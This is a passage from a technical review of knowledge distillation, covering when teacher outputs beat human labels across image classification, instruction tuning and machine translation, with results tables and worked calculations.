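| 40% | 65.7 | +0.6 | +8.8 | 82.4 | −0.2 | +3.3 |
| 100% | 74.4 | +0.5 | +2.1 | 85.4 | +0.3 | +1.5 |

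With 10% of the CIFAR-100 training data, the student trained on labels classifies 35.4% of the test images correctly, and distillation adds 25.5 points. The distilled student is more accurate than a label-trained student with twice the data, but less accurate than one with four times the data. With all the data, distillation adds only 2.1 points. With 2% of the data, neither student learns much, and distillation adds fewer points than at 10%. However, it multiplies accuracy by about 1.8, compared with 1.7 at 10%.

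The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where the gain peaked at about 15 points. It also appeared in small GPT-style language models trained on books, where the gain peaked at about 10%. But only the bottom row of the table compares a teacher and student with the same data, so what the teacher learned from its extra data probably accounts for much of the 25.5 points. Although distillation needed less data, in two of three teacher–student pairs on books it needed more computation than label training to reach the same quality, because the teacher also has to process every training example.

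### Label smoothing

Label smoothing softens a label without using a teacher. It takes a share $\alpha$ of the probability away from the correct answer and spreads it evenly over all $K$ answers:

$$\text{target}(k) = (1-\alpha)\,[k = y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $y$ is the label, and the bracket is 1 for the labelled category and 0 for the others. With 100 categories and $\alpha = 0.1$, the labelled category gets 0.901 and every other category gets 0.001. The target for a picture of a fox therefore gives "lorry" the same probability as "wolf". These targets discourage extremely confident predictions, which can reduce overfitting.

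Some researchers had argued that distillation works mainly by smoothing the labels, a simple form of the regularisation explanation in which the teacher's knowledge would hardly matter. This is hard to rule out with the full dataset, where smoothing and distillation both give small gains. But on CIFAR-100, the gain from distillation is twelve times as large with a tenth of the data as with all of it, while smoothing adds about half a point at every share, so smoothing can't explain the growth. On CIFAR-10, smoothing slightly lowers accuracy at four of the five shares.

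The smoothing in this test was mild, with nine-tenths of the weight left on the ordinary label. Stronger smoothing might have helped more, but no amount of smoothing adds information about the picture beyond its label. The test doesn't rule out Gordon and Duh's version of the regularisation explanation, in which teacher outputs act as extra examples.

### The error of a few labels and the error of a teacher

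Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) formalise the noise explanation in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*. An input often has several possible answers, each with some true probability. Ideally, a student would minimise its average loss over all of them, weighted by these probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the label, which is one answer drawn at random. The resulting estimate of the loss is correct on average, but with few examples it depends heavily on which labels were drawn.

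A teacher that knew the true probabilities would remove this source of chance. Menon and colleagues call it a Bayes teacher, and prove that the loss computed from its probabilities never varies more from sample to sample than the loss computed from labels. The two vary equally only if every input has a single possible answer, or if the student's loss is the same for all possible answers. In their simulation of a problem with known probabilities, students trained on those probabilities were noticeably more accurate than students trained on labels when there were few examples, but the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

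Real teachers only approximate the true probabilities. For any student $f$, Menon and colleagues bound the error in its estimated loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde{R}-R)^2\bigr] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{V}\bigl[p_t(x)^{\top}\ell(f(x))\bigr] + O\bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t(x)-p^*(x)\rVert_2\bigr)^2$$

$R$ is the true average loss, and $\tilde{R}$ is the estimate from the teacher's targets on $N$ examples. The teacher's probabilities are $p_t$, the true ones are $p^*$, and $\ell$ lists the loss for each possible answer. More examples shrink the variance term but not the last term, which measures how far $p_t$ is from $p^*$.

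A small calculation shows how the two kinds of error compare. Suppose that the true probability of an answer is 0.7 and a student estimates it from $n$ labels, by counting how often that answer occurs. The expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n} = \frac{0.21}{n}$$

A teacher that is always off by 0.05 has a squared error of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, however many labels the student has. If the student makes its own estimate from labels, its squared error is 84 times the teacher's with one label and 8.4 times with ten. The two errors are equal at $n = 84$ labels. With 1,000 labels the student's error is 0.00021, about a twelfth of the teacher's, so learning from the labels is more accurate than copying the teacher.

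The calculation assumes that all $n$ labels are independent draws for the same input. Real datasets usually have one label per input, so a student has to pool inputs that it treats as similar, and the figure of 84 doesn't show how many pictures or sentences it would need. The calculation also assumes that the student copies the teacher's probability exactly and that the teacher's error is fixed, but in practice this error depends on the teacher's own data. A teacher that had estimated the probability from 84 labels would have an expected squared error of 0.0025, so a student would need as much data as the teacher to match it. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, the advantage does end at a share of the teacher's data close to 1 when student and teacher have the same architecture.

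The number of labels needed also depends on how uncertain the answer is. If the true probability is 0.99, the error from labels is 0.0099 divided by $n$, and labels become as accurate as the same teacher at $n = 4$.

*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) shows that, for linear classifiers, soft targets can help even when the labels have no noise. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is at least zero. It can also convert the total into a probability. The student can reverse this conversion to recover the total, so each soft target gives it one equation about the teacher's weights.

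Suppose a teacher has two features with weights 1 and 2. It gives the input (1, 0) a probability of 0.73 and the input (0, 1) a probability of 0.88. Converting these probabilities back to weighted sums gives 1 and 2, which are the weights. Hard targets would be "yes" for both inputs, and the student could learn from them only that neither weight is negative. In general, a student with as many examples as features recovers the teacher exactly. With fewer, it learns the best approximation its examples allow, and adding examples never makes that approximation worse.

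In this setting the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. Phuong and Lampert count an error only where the student disagrees with the teacher, so their theorem is about how fast a student can copy its teacher. They prove it only for linear models.

### Right ranking, wrong probabilities

Both arguments depend on soft targets. In the example with a true probability of 0.7, a teacher that estimates 0.65 still ranks the right answer first. But its hard target sets the probability to 1, which gives a squared error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. That is 36 times the error of its soft target and worse than the expected error from three labels (0.07).

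The hard target is always the more probable answer, while a majority vote among three labels gives that answer only 78% of the time. A student that copies the hard target will do well on a score that counts only the best answer and badly on one that depends on probabilities. Kim and Rush's students, for example, did well on BLEU but badly on perplexity.

Discarding the teacher's probabilities can harm a student even if only the best answer counts, because the student also uses them to learn about other inputs. Menon and colleagues built artificial teachers with identical accuracy and distorted their probabilities either towards certainty or towards an even split. Students were most accurate with the undistorted probabilities. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, replacing the teacher's probabilities with its top answer consistently reduced the gain, especially with small shares of the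 data, while raising the temperature increased the gain.

Hard targets help image classifiers little because a teacher has usually learned its training images almost perfectly. In *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (Park, Yeom and Lee, 2026), the standard CIFAR-100 teacher classifies 99.97% of its training images correctly. Its top answer on those images is therefore nearly always the label, so training a student on it is nearly the same as ordinary label training. A translation teacher's output for a training sentence often differs from the human translation, so training on its hard targets is not the same as training on the labels. The large gains from soft targets are therefore weak evidence about sequence-level distillation.

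Random samples from the teacher also don't recover the advantage of soft targets unless there are many of them. In the example, $n$ sampled answers have about the same sampling error as $n$ human answers, plus the teacher's own error. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that random samples trained translation students about as well as human translations did. But a teacher can produce any number of answers to the same input, while most datasets contain only one. With 84 samples from a teacher that is off by 0.05, the expected squared error is about 0.005, compared with 0.21 for a single label.

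### Students that resemble their teachers

Another explanation, based on Hinton's "dark knowledge", is that the student learns to represent inputs as the teacher does. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* tests this with centred kernel alignment, a measure of whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. On images, distilled students resembled the teacher more than label-trained students did. The difference was largest when students were trained on small shares of the data, where distillation also gave a large gain in accuracy. Distilled students that started from different random weights also resembled each other more than label-trained ones did.

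On text, distillation improved perplexity, but the distilled student was often less similar internally to its teacher than the label-trained student was. If students improved by adopting the teacher's internal organisation, similarity and performance should have risen together here as well. On CIFAR-10 the teacher and student had the same small architecture, while on books the teacher had 336 million parameters and the student 67 million. This mismatch may explain some of the difference between the image and text results.

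The best-supported explanation for image classifiers may therefore not apply to sequence-level distillation, because its students work with text, where the resemblance was missing, and learn from hard targets.

### Where labels win

The teacher's errors eventually limit how much a student gains from more data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* tested when this happens on a version of CIFAR-10 with about 6 million synthetic images, training the teacher on 60,000 of them. When students had more data than the teacher, those trained on its outputs levelled off slightly above its accuracy, while those trained on labels kept improving and overtook them.

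If the student is larger than the teacher, training on labels can catch up with training on the teacher's outputs at a smaller share of the teacher's data. The paper proposes that this share is inversely proportional to the student's size relative to the teacher's. It reports that labels caught up at 70% of the teacher's data on CIFAR-10, with a student about 77 times the teacher's size, and at 8.3% on books, with a student about four times the teacher's size.

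These two points alone don't show an inverse relation. The student with the larger size advantage has the later crossover, the opposite of what the relation predicts, though the datasets and architectures differ too much for this to refute it. In each dataset, the crossover is below the value of about 1 for students of equal size. If it fell from there in strict inverse proportion to the student's size advantage, the crossovers would be at 1.3% and 25%. Several student sizes on a single dataset would make a better test.

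Lanzillotta and colleagues also tested a more practical case, in which the teacher was a classifier already trained on the very large ImageNet-21k dataset, with only its last layer retrained on each of six smaller datasets. They chose the students' training settings to suit training on labels and reused them for distillation, which if anything favours the students trained on labels.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Teacher's accuracy | Student, labels | Student, distilled |
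|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1,020 | 86.6 | 35.8 | 41.4 |
| Textures | 1,880 | 67.4 | 28.4 | 37.0 |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 45.2 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Caltech (objects) | 7,810 | 94.0 | 71.6 | 74.0 |
| Cars | 8,144 | 55.0 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Food | 75,750 | 70.8 | 81.8 | 75.1 |

Training on labels gave better results only on food, the largest dataset, where the label-trained student led by 6.7 points. The teacher scored 70.8% on food, and the distilled student did somewhat better than that. On cars, the teacher was less accurate than either student, but the distilled student still beat the label-trained one by 3.6 points. A poor teacher's probabilities apparently helped when students had about 40 pictures of each type of car, but hurt when they had 750 pictures of each dish. The apparent gain on aircraft is smaller than the variation between runs.

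### Smaller teachers for smaller datasets

A more accurate teacher does not always produce a more accurate student. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), Cho and Hariharan trained a ResNet-18 on all of ImageNet with teachers of increasing size. Its error was 30.24% without a teacher, 30.57% with a ResNet-18 teacher, 30.79% with a ResNet-34 and 30.95% with a ResNet-50, although each teacher was more accurate than the one before. They concluded that a small student lacks the capacity to imitate a large teacher.

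Their remedy was to switch the student to labels alone partway through training. Its error then fell to between 29.0% and 29.4% with these three teachers, lower than without a teacher. Mittal and colleagues' translation students, by contrast, had lower BLEU scores after switching to human targets. Cho and Hariharan also found that large teachers produced better students if the teachers' own training had stopped early.

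Menon and colleagues offered a different reason why an accurate teacher can produce a poor student. They distilled teachers of increasing depth into a small network on CIFAR-100. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less reliable, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. Large networks tend to be overconfident, so they can rank the answers better than a small network and still give worse probabilities.

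The amount of data the student has also matters. In *Distilling the Knowledge in Data Pruning*, Ben-Baruch, Botach and colleagues (2024) found that when they kept only a small fraction of the training data, larger teachers lowered the student's accuracy, and teachers smaller than the student could raise it. Park and colleagues investigated why. They trained ResNet-34 teachers of different widths on all of CIFAR-100 and used each to teach a ResNet-18, which also learned from the labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

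| Teacher's width | Teacher, training pictures | Teacher, new pictures | Student, all data | Student, half | Student, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.97 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 73.2 | 46.9 |
| 16 | 99.3 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 |
| 8 | 91.9 | 67.4 | 75.4 | 73.5 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 57.3 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 59.3 |

The widest of these teachers gave the best student when the student trained on all the data. With a tenth of the data, the student did 15.6 points better with the teacher of width 8 than with the widest one, even though the width-8 teacher has about 1/63 as many parameters and is 12 points less accurate. Mismatched capacity cannot explain this reversal, because the sizes of the teachers and the student don't change with the amount of data.

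A better explanation is that the wide teacher is almost certain about pictures it has already learned, so its targets for them are close to plain labels. The narrow teacher has learned them less thoroughly and gives noticeable probability to similar categories, such as "pear" and "orange" for a picture of another fruit. Menon and colleagues' bound doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that teacher and student learn from separate examples.

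Softening the wide teacher's targets with a higher temperature did not solve the problem. With the best temperature for each teacher, the wide teacher's student reached 47.3% accuracy and the narrow teacher's student reached 63.7%. Park and colleagues then built hybrid targets, which combined one teacher's ranking of the categories with the other's set of scores. Giving the wide teacher the narrow teacher's scores added 8.2 points to the student's accuracy, giving it the narrow teacher's ranking added 3.8, and using both added the full 15.6. So the narrow teacher was less confident and also ranked the categories more usefully.

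On ImageNet, where the teachers were publicly available networks of different depths, the advantage was smaller but in the same direction. With a tenth of the data, students reached 54.0% accuracy with a ResNet-10 teacher and 49.0% with a ResNet-50 teacher. *Small for Small*, another 2026 study, also found that smaller, less confident or partly trained teachers produce better students when data are scarce.

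The rule is less consistent for vision transformers, which apply the Transformer architecture to images. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the smallest teacher produced the best student (43.7%), but students of the two medium-sized teachers did far worse (28.4% and 30.5%) than the largest teacher's student (37.8%). The student of a large teacher first trained on a much bigger image collection came close to the best, at 41.7%. With 30% of the data, it beat the smallest teacher's student, 60.1% to 58.1%. That large teacher could pass on knowledge from outside CIFAR-100. Extra knowledge can't explain why the narrow ResNet teachers produced better students than the wide ones, because they had no outside knowledge and had learned less from the same images.

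## Instruction tuning in 2026: a gain that disappears as data grow

A language model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, until it reliably does what users ask.

Liu and colleagues tested distillation during instruction tuning on subsets of Tülu 3, a dataset of 939,000 instruction-response pairs. The smallest subset had 10,000 pairs. On each subset, they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher and trained students with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

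They scored every student on five tests and averaged the results. BBH contains reasoning problems, GPQA has very hard science questions, and MMLU-Pro has exam questions with ten possible answers. IFEval has about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, and InFoBench measures how many detailed requirements a response meets.

### Grading the student's own answers

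Most of their runs use generalised distillation, which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) introduced in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*. Like word-level distillation, it uses the teacher's probabilities as targets, but only some of the text comes from the dataset. The student writes the rest itself, and the teacher gives its own probabilities at every position in the student's response:

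$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[D(y,x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat{y}\sim p_S}\bigl[D(\hat{y},x)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is an instruction, $y$ is the dataset's response, and $\hat{y}$ is a response sampled from the student's distribution $p_S$. $D$ is the average distance between the teacher's and the student's probabilities over the words of a response. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so half of the training text comes from the student.

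Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a company's account of a closely related method, illustrates the idea with chess. Training on finished teacher outputs is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. Having the teacher grade the student's own text is more like using a chess program that rates each of the novice's moves. In one example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher penalises the words that begin this reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it.

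### The gain at each dataset size

Each cell gives the average score after ordinary fine-tuning, then after generalised distillation, with the difference in brackets.

| Training pairs | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17.4 → 18.0 (+0.6) | 26.9 → 29.3 (+2.4) | 42.6 → 44.7 (+2.1) |
| 20,000 | 20.4 → 21.8 (+1.5) | 30.3 → 32.3 (+2.0) | 47.1 → 48.2 (+1.0) |
| 40,000 | 23.3 → 24.6 (+1.3) | 34.6 → 35.7 (+1.0) | 46.3 → 46.9 (+0.6) |
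| 80,000 | 24.1 → 24.2 (+0.1) | 36.6 → 36.1 (−0.5) | 48.7 → 48.2 (−0.5) |
| 150,000 | 24.9 → 26.3 (+1.4) | 39.1 → 38.9 (−0.2) | 50.6 → 49.8 (−0.8) |
| 500,000 | 25.0 → 24.8 (−0.1) | 40.7 → 40.8 (+0.1) | 51.2 → 51.4 (+0.1) |
| 939,000 | 28.6 → 29.5 (+0.9) | 40.7 → 40.8 (+0.1) | 51.6 → 51.5 (−0.1) |

Below 80,000 pairs, distillation helps students of every size. Above that, the two larger students gain almost nothing or lose slightly, while the smallest gains at some dataset sizes but not others. Translation students similarly gained least when they had the most data. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 5 points with 10,000 pairs, but the largest average gain in their detailed results is 2.4 points.

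The averages also combine opposite effects on different tests. With 20,000 to 500,000 pairs, distillation lowered the 8-billion-parameter student's BBH score by 2.0 to 5.7 points. It raised the same student's IFEval score by 2.8 to 4.4 points at every size up to 150,000 pairs, after which the gain vanished. For the two smaller students, distillation improved IFEval at all nine dataset sizes, including the full one, where the gains were 3.3 and 1.3 points. One point on IFEval is about five prompts, so any single difference could be chance, but a gain at every size probably isn't. For small students, the gain in following instructions shrinks less than the average gain does.

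Part of the low-data gain may come from longer training. Liu and colleagues distilled students that had already been fine-tuned on the same subset in the ordinary way, because these did better than students distilled straight from pretraining. Each stage made two passes through the data in batches of 128, so with 10,000 pairs the ordinary student received about 156 updates and the distilled student about twice as many. Extra passes could matter a great deal with so few updates, but less with 939,000 pairs, where two passes already give more than 14,000 updates. A student given four passes of ordinary fine-tuning would be a fairer baseline.

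### Finished teacher outputs on the full dataset

The low-data curve comes from generalised distillation, so it doesn't show how sequence-level distillation would do with 10,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues tested the sequence-level method only on the full dataset, with five sampled teacher outputs per instruction. They then repeated the comparison with another model family, Qwen2.5, using a 7-billion-parameter student and a 72-billion-parameter teacher.

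| Student | Training method | BBH | IFEval | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | ordinary fine-tuning | 43.4 | 69.5 | 51.57 |
| | generalised distillation | 42.9 | 69.0 | 51.52 |
| | sequence-level distillation | 42.2 | 63.6 | 50.53 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | ordinary fine-tuning | 29.9 | 64.9 | 51.16 |
| | generalised distillation | 19.7 | 65.1 | 49.16 |
| | sequence-level distillation | 26.4 | 65.3 | 49.72 |

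For the Llama student, sequence-level distillation lowered the IFEval score by 5.9 points but changed the other four scores by less than 1.5 points each. The IFEval drop may be because the teacher fails about one IFEval prompt in six, so some of its training responses probably break the instructions too. But the Qwen student's IFEval score did not drop, so this isn't a general weakness of the method. In the Qwen runs, the whole drop in scores from generalised distillation comes from BBH.

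Liu and colleagues used one distillation method for the curve, citing the finding by Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* that methods differ little for language models. The choice can matter when there is little data, though. Agarwal and colleagues distilled a 77-million-parameter student to summarise news articles by training it on its own summaries with the teacher's feedback. Using 5% of the articles and no human summaries, this method outperformed word-level distillation on the full dataset with human summaries.

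*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that students trained on fixed teacher outputs always did worse than students that learned from feedback on their own text. The gap was less than one point when teacher and student came from the same base model, but it reached 28.4 points when the teacher was far weaker than the student.

### A teacher that had learned from other data

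Liu and colleagues suspected that distillation stopped helping because the teacher had learned only from the same dataset as the student. They replaced that teacher with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model tuned on broader data and with human feedback. When trained on all 939,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter student scored about 4 points higher on average with the new teacher than with the original.

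They also compared the training student with a frozen copy that processed the same batches without learning. With the new teacher, the training student's loss fell steadily further below the frozen copy's. With the original teacher, the difference fluctuated and was often negative, so the student was hardly getting closer to its teacher.

This is good evidence for the extra-knowledge explanation because the teacher's size, the student and the instructions stayed the same, and overfitting is unlikely to be the main problem with this much data. But the new teacher may also have had a more uniform style that was easier for a small student to copy, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of knowledge.

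However, a teacher needs more than greater knowledge to help a student. The original teacher averaged 66.4 on the five tests, almost 15 points above the student, and scored 57.4 against the student's 34.7 on MMLU-Pro, yet distillation on the shared instructions transferred almost none of this advantage. Liu and colleagues suggest that the student had already recovered most of the teacher's knowledge. That can't be right in general, because the teacher clearly knew things that the student did not, but it may be right about whatever knowledge the Tülu instructions bring out.

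Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, where students learned only from feedback on their own text. In two model families, students improved little in maths when they learned from a larger teacher from the same training pipeline. They improved much more when that teacher had been trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

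They then reversed the setup. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already improved through reinforcement learning, and the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that had not had this training but scored slightly higher. The student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning. Using the student's own earlier version as the teacher had almost exactly the same effect. The larger teacher's advantage evidently didn't carry over into its word-by-word feedback.

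Developers of commercial models also use teachers with more training. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report by the French company Mistral on its models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, describes instruction tuning with a larger model, Mistral Medium 3, as the teacher. In pretraining, a stronger teacher did not always produce a stronger student, but in instruction tuning, stronger teachers continued to help.

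### Who wrote the ground truth

Liu and colleagues call the dataset human-annotated, but language models wrote much of it. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Tülu 3 team combined existing collections with new material. One collection, WildChat, consists of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so a model wrote the replies. Where the team lacked examples of following instructions, maths, coding or safety, it used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate prompts. The team generally kept existing responses written by people or a leading model, and used GPT-4o to write missing responses and replace those from weaker models. Maths makes up 36% of the dataset and coding 15%, and researchers often fine-tune on model-written solutions in both subjects.

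Ordinary fine-tuning on Tülu 3 is therefore already partly sequence-level distillation, with GPT-4o and other models as teachers. Liu and colleagues' main comparison is mostly between the responses of strong outside models and the probabilities of a Llama model trained on those responses. If students learn better from model-written text because it is simpler, less noisy or more familiar, the baseline students already have part of that benefit. The lack of a gain on the full dataset is thus weak evidence about whether teacher outputs beat human answers. It is better evidence about whether a teacher helps when the student can train directly on the responses the teacher learned from.

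The same problem affects other studies of instruction tuning. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction data is increasingly synthetic and that this makes a dataset's origin harder to trace.

### Synthetic data first, human data second

The task-specific experiments used much smaller datasets, which Liu and colleagues also describe as human-annotated. The tasks were translation between Assamese and English (997 examples), summarising dialogues (1,000) and answering school science questions from ARC-Challenge (1,100). The students had already been instruction-tuned on Tülu 3.

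To get more data, Liu and colleagues prompted a 70-billion-parameter model with ten training examples to write a new input of the same kind. They repeated this until they had 100,000 inputs per task, then had the teacher answer them. They combined this synthetic data with the original human examples in two ways. In the first, the student learned from both together, using generalised distillation. In the second, it learned from the synthetic pairs by ordinary fine-tuning, then from the human examples by generalised distillation. Translation is scored with COMET, summaries with ROUGE-L and science questions by accuracy.

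| Task | Student | Ordinary fine-tuning | Generalised distillation | With synthetic data mixed in | Synthetic first, human second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1 billion | 68.0 | 69.9 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| | 3 billion | 78.9 | 79.4 | 82.4 | 82.7 |
| | 8 billion | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Summaries | 1 billion | 37.0 | 38.6 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| | 3 billion | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.2 | 44.0 |
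| | 8 billion | 41.6 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 44.3 |
| Science | 1 billion | 26.7 | 38.1 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| | 3 billion | 64.3 | 68.7 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| | 8 billion | 78.0 | 77.1 | 85.4 | 85.7 |

Without synthetic data, generalised distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning in eight of nine cases, and the smallest student gained most on every task. Synthetic data helped far more, especially in science, where the smallest student rose from 26.7%, about chance level for four options, to 70%. But with Liu and colleagues' settings, two passes through 1,000 examples amount to about 16 updates, against more than 1,500 for the synthetic data. Some of the improvement must come from the additional training, and the experiment has no students trained on 100,000 human answers for comparison. Most of the gain came from the first moderate amount of synthetic data, and further examples added less and less.

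The order of training mattered most for summaries, where training on synthetic data first and human examples second beat mixing the two by 0.9 to 2.4 points. In translation and science the advantage was at most about half a point. Overlap with a human summary depends heavily on style and length, and a student that finishes on human examples probably keeps more of their style. Science questions have one right answer, so style matters less.

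*A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports the same benefit for models that detect which aspects of a course students mention in their reviews. Models trained on synthetic reviews before real ones beat models trained only on real reviews at every dataset size, and needed roughly half as many real reviews when data were scarce. Their performance converged as the training data approached the full set of real reviews. The synthetic data helped even though a strict check of 250 sampled reviews confirmed only 42% of the labels.

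Training a student first on a weaker teacher's outputs can do lasting damage. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, a specialised teacher with 0.5 billion parameters taught students with 3, 7 and 14 billion. Students that trained on the teacher's finished outputs before receiving feedback on their own text ended up 6.6, 15.7 and 19.4 points, respectively, below those that received feedback from the start. A single pass through the teacher's outputs had pulled every student down to near the teacher's score.

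## When the human targets are the weak point: web-crawled translations and speech transcripts

The simplest reason a student might learn more from a teacher's answers is that they are better than the human ones. "Ground truth" often means whatever text people had put on the web. Crawlers build translation datasets by pairing pages that appear to match, and some of the pairs are bad translations or don't match at all. Online transcripts have similar problems. *OLMoASR* (2025), which describes an open speech recogniser, notes that other speech recognisers produced many of these transcripts. If this explanation is right, the gain should be large where the human answers are unreliable and small where people prepared them carefully.

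### One million generated translations against 296 million crawled ones

Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag (2024), in *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*, used Google's large language model PaLM 2 Bison as the teacher. They gave it news text in English and German, with five example translations in the prompt. The resulting dataset, NewsPaLM, has about a million single sentences in each direction, plus 926,000 English and 769,000 German passages of up to 512 tokens.

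They compared it with the 296 million sentence pairs, mostly from the web, that the organisers of the WMT 2023 competition supplied for training. The students were Transformers with 602 million parameters. The table gives their scores on COMET, the learned measure of translation quality. "First answers" are the teacher's greedy translations, and "selected" translations are the best of 512 candidates, chosen by methods explained below. In the last two rows, the student trained on the crawled pairs first and then on teacher outputs.

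| Student's training data | English–German, 2023 test | German–English, 2023 test | English–German, 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 296 million crawled pairs | 78.8 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| Best million crawled pairs | 43.2 | 57.3 | 49.4 |
| First answers, sentences and passages | 81.7 | 83.3 | 77.8 |
| Selected sentences | 72.1 | 80.6 | 69.9 |
| Selected passages | 80.6 | 82.3 | 76.7 |
| Crawled pairs, then first answers | 81.5 | 84.1 | 80.2 |
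| Crawled pairs, then selected sentences | 82.7 | 84.6 | 81.0 |

On the 2023 English–German test, a student trained on fewer than two million of the teacher's first answers scored 2.9 points higher than one trained on the whole crawled collection. On the 2024 test, the lead disappeared, partly because all of the teacher's translations were of news. On the news part of that test, the student trained on selected passages scored 84.0 and the student trained on crawled pairs scored 81.2. On literary texts, the first scored 68.0 and the second 76.0.

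The crawled dataset may contain closer to 30 times as much text as NewsPaLM. Finkelstein and colleagues describe it as 300 times larger, but they count a whole passage as one example, and an English passage in NewsPaLM is about ten times as long as a sentence. The passages also gave the student practice with long inputs, which matters because both English–German tests consist of paragraphs. Only about 1% of the crawled sentences came with the document boundaries needed to build passages.

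The closest thing to an equal comparison uses a million single sentences from each source. Finkelstein and colleagues picked the best million crawled pairs with an automatic quality score. The student trained on them scored 43.2, against 72.1 for the student trained on the teacher's selected sentences. A gap this large is hard to explain without a real difference in the data, but the source sentences also differ, and a filter that keeps 0.3% of a collection may favour a narrow kind of sentence. There were no human translations of the same news sentences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the translations from the effect of the source sentences.

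The crawled translations were still useful. In every column, the best result came from a student trained on them first and then on the teacher's translations. With only a quarter of the selected sentences, this student's English–German score fell from 82.7 to 82.1, while the score of a student that started from random weights fell from 72.1 to 59.8. A student that can already translate into German evidently needs only a modest number of good examples to improve.

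### Choosing among 512 candidates

For each input, the teacher wrote 512 candidate translations by random sampling, leaving out words to which it gave a probability below 2%. For single sentences, the researchers then used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which keeps the candidate most similar on average to all the candidates in the set $\mathcal{H}$:

$$h^{\text{mbr}} = \underset{h\in\mathcal{H}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{H}} u(h,y)$$

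The function $u(h,y)$ scores candidate $h$ as if $y$ were the reference. Suppose there are only three candidates for the German sentence about free cancellation:

- A: "Room cancellations are free of charge up to 15 days before arrival"
- B: "Cancelling a room is free up to 15 days before arrival"
- C: "Rooms are free up to 15 days before arrival"

Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between A and B, 0.4 between A and C, and 0.5 between B and C, and each candidate scores 1 against itself. The average is 0.73 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.63 for C, so the method keeps B. Even if the teacher gave its highest probability to C, which is wrong, minimum Bayes risk decoding would reject it because it differs from most of the teacher's other candidates.

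Quality estimation uses a model to score each candidate separately against the source sentence. If candidates A, B and C score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, the method keeps A. Scoring 512 candidates this way takes only 512 scores, while minimum Bayes risk decoding compares every ordered pair, which takes about 262,000. Finkelstein and colleagues used quality estimation for the passages partly because it needs less computation.

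Both methods add information that the teacher's first answer lacks. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the teacher's whole range of likely answers, a little like a vote. Both also use what the scoring model has learned about good translations, mostly from human ratings. Unlike Kim and Rush's interpolation, neither needs a human translation of the input.

Finkelstein and colleagues also fine-tuned the teacher on translations selected from its own outputs. Its COMET score rose from 84.5 to 85.6 on English–German and from 85.4 to 86.3 on German–English, although no stronger model had written any of the training text. They did not fine-tune it on its own first answers, so some of the improvement may come from replacing a five-example prompt with fine-tuning.

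But better answers did not always make better training data. Students that started from random weights did better with first answers than with a mixture of selected sentences and passages in the same proportions (81.7 against 79.7 on English–German). Students already trained on crawled pairs did better with the selected mixture (82.5 against 81.5). Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that the selected translations are freer and therefore harder to learn. In one of their examples, the first answer follows the structure of the English sentence, while the selected one splits it in two and reads more naturally in German.

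They tested this by changing the order of training. A student trained on first answers and then on selected translations scored 82.8, while one trained in the opposite order scored 81.5. This agrees with the simplification explanation, in which a student benefits from uniform targets early in training, even when better ones are available, and from the better ones later.

### Measures that both choose and judge

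A student trained on translations chosen by one measure may only learn to produce translations that score well on that measure. Finkelstein and colleagues selected sentences with BLEURT and passages with a version of MetricX, so they judged the students mainly with COMET.

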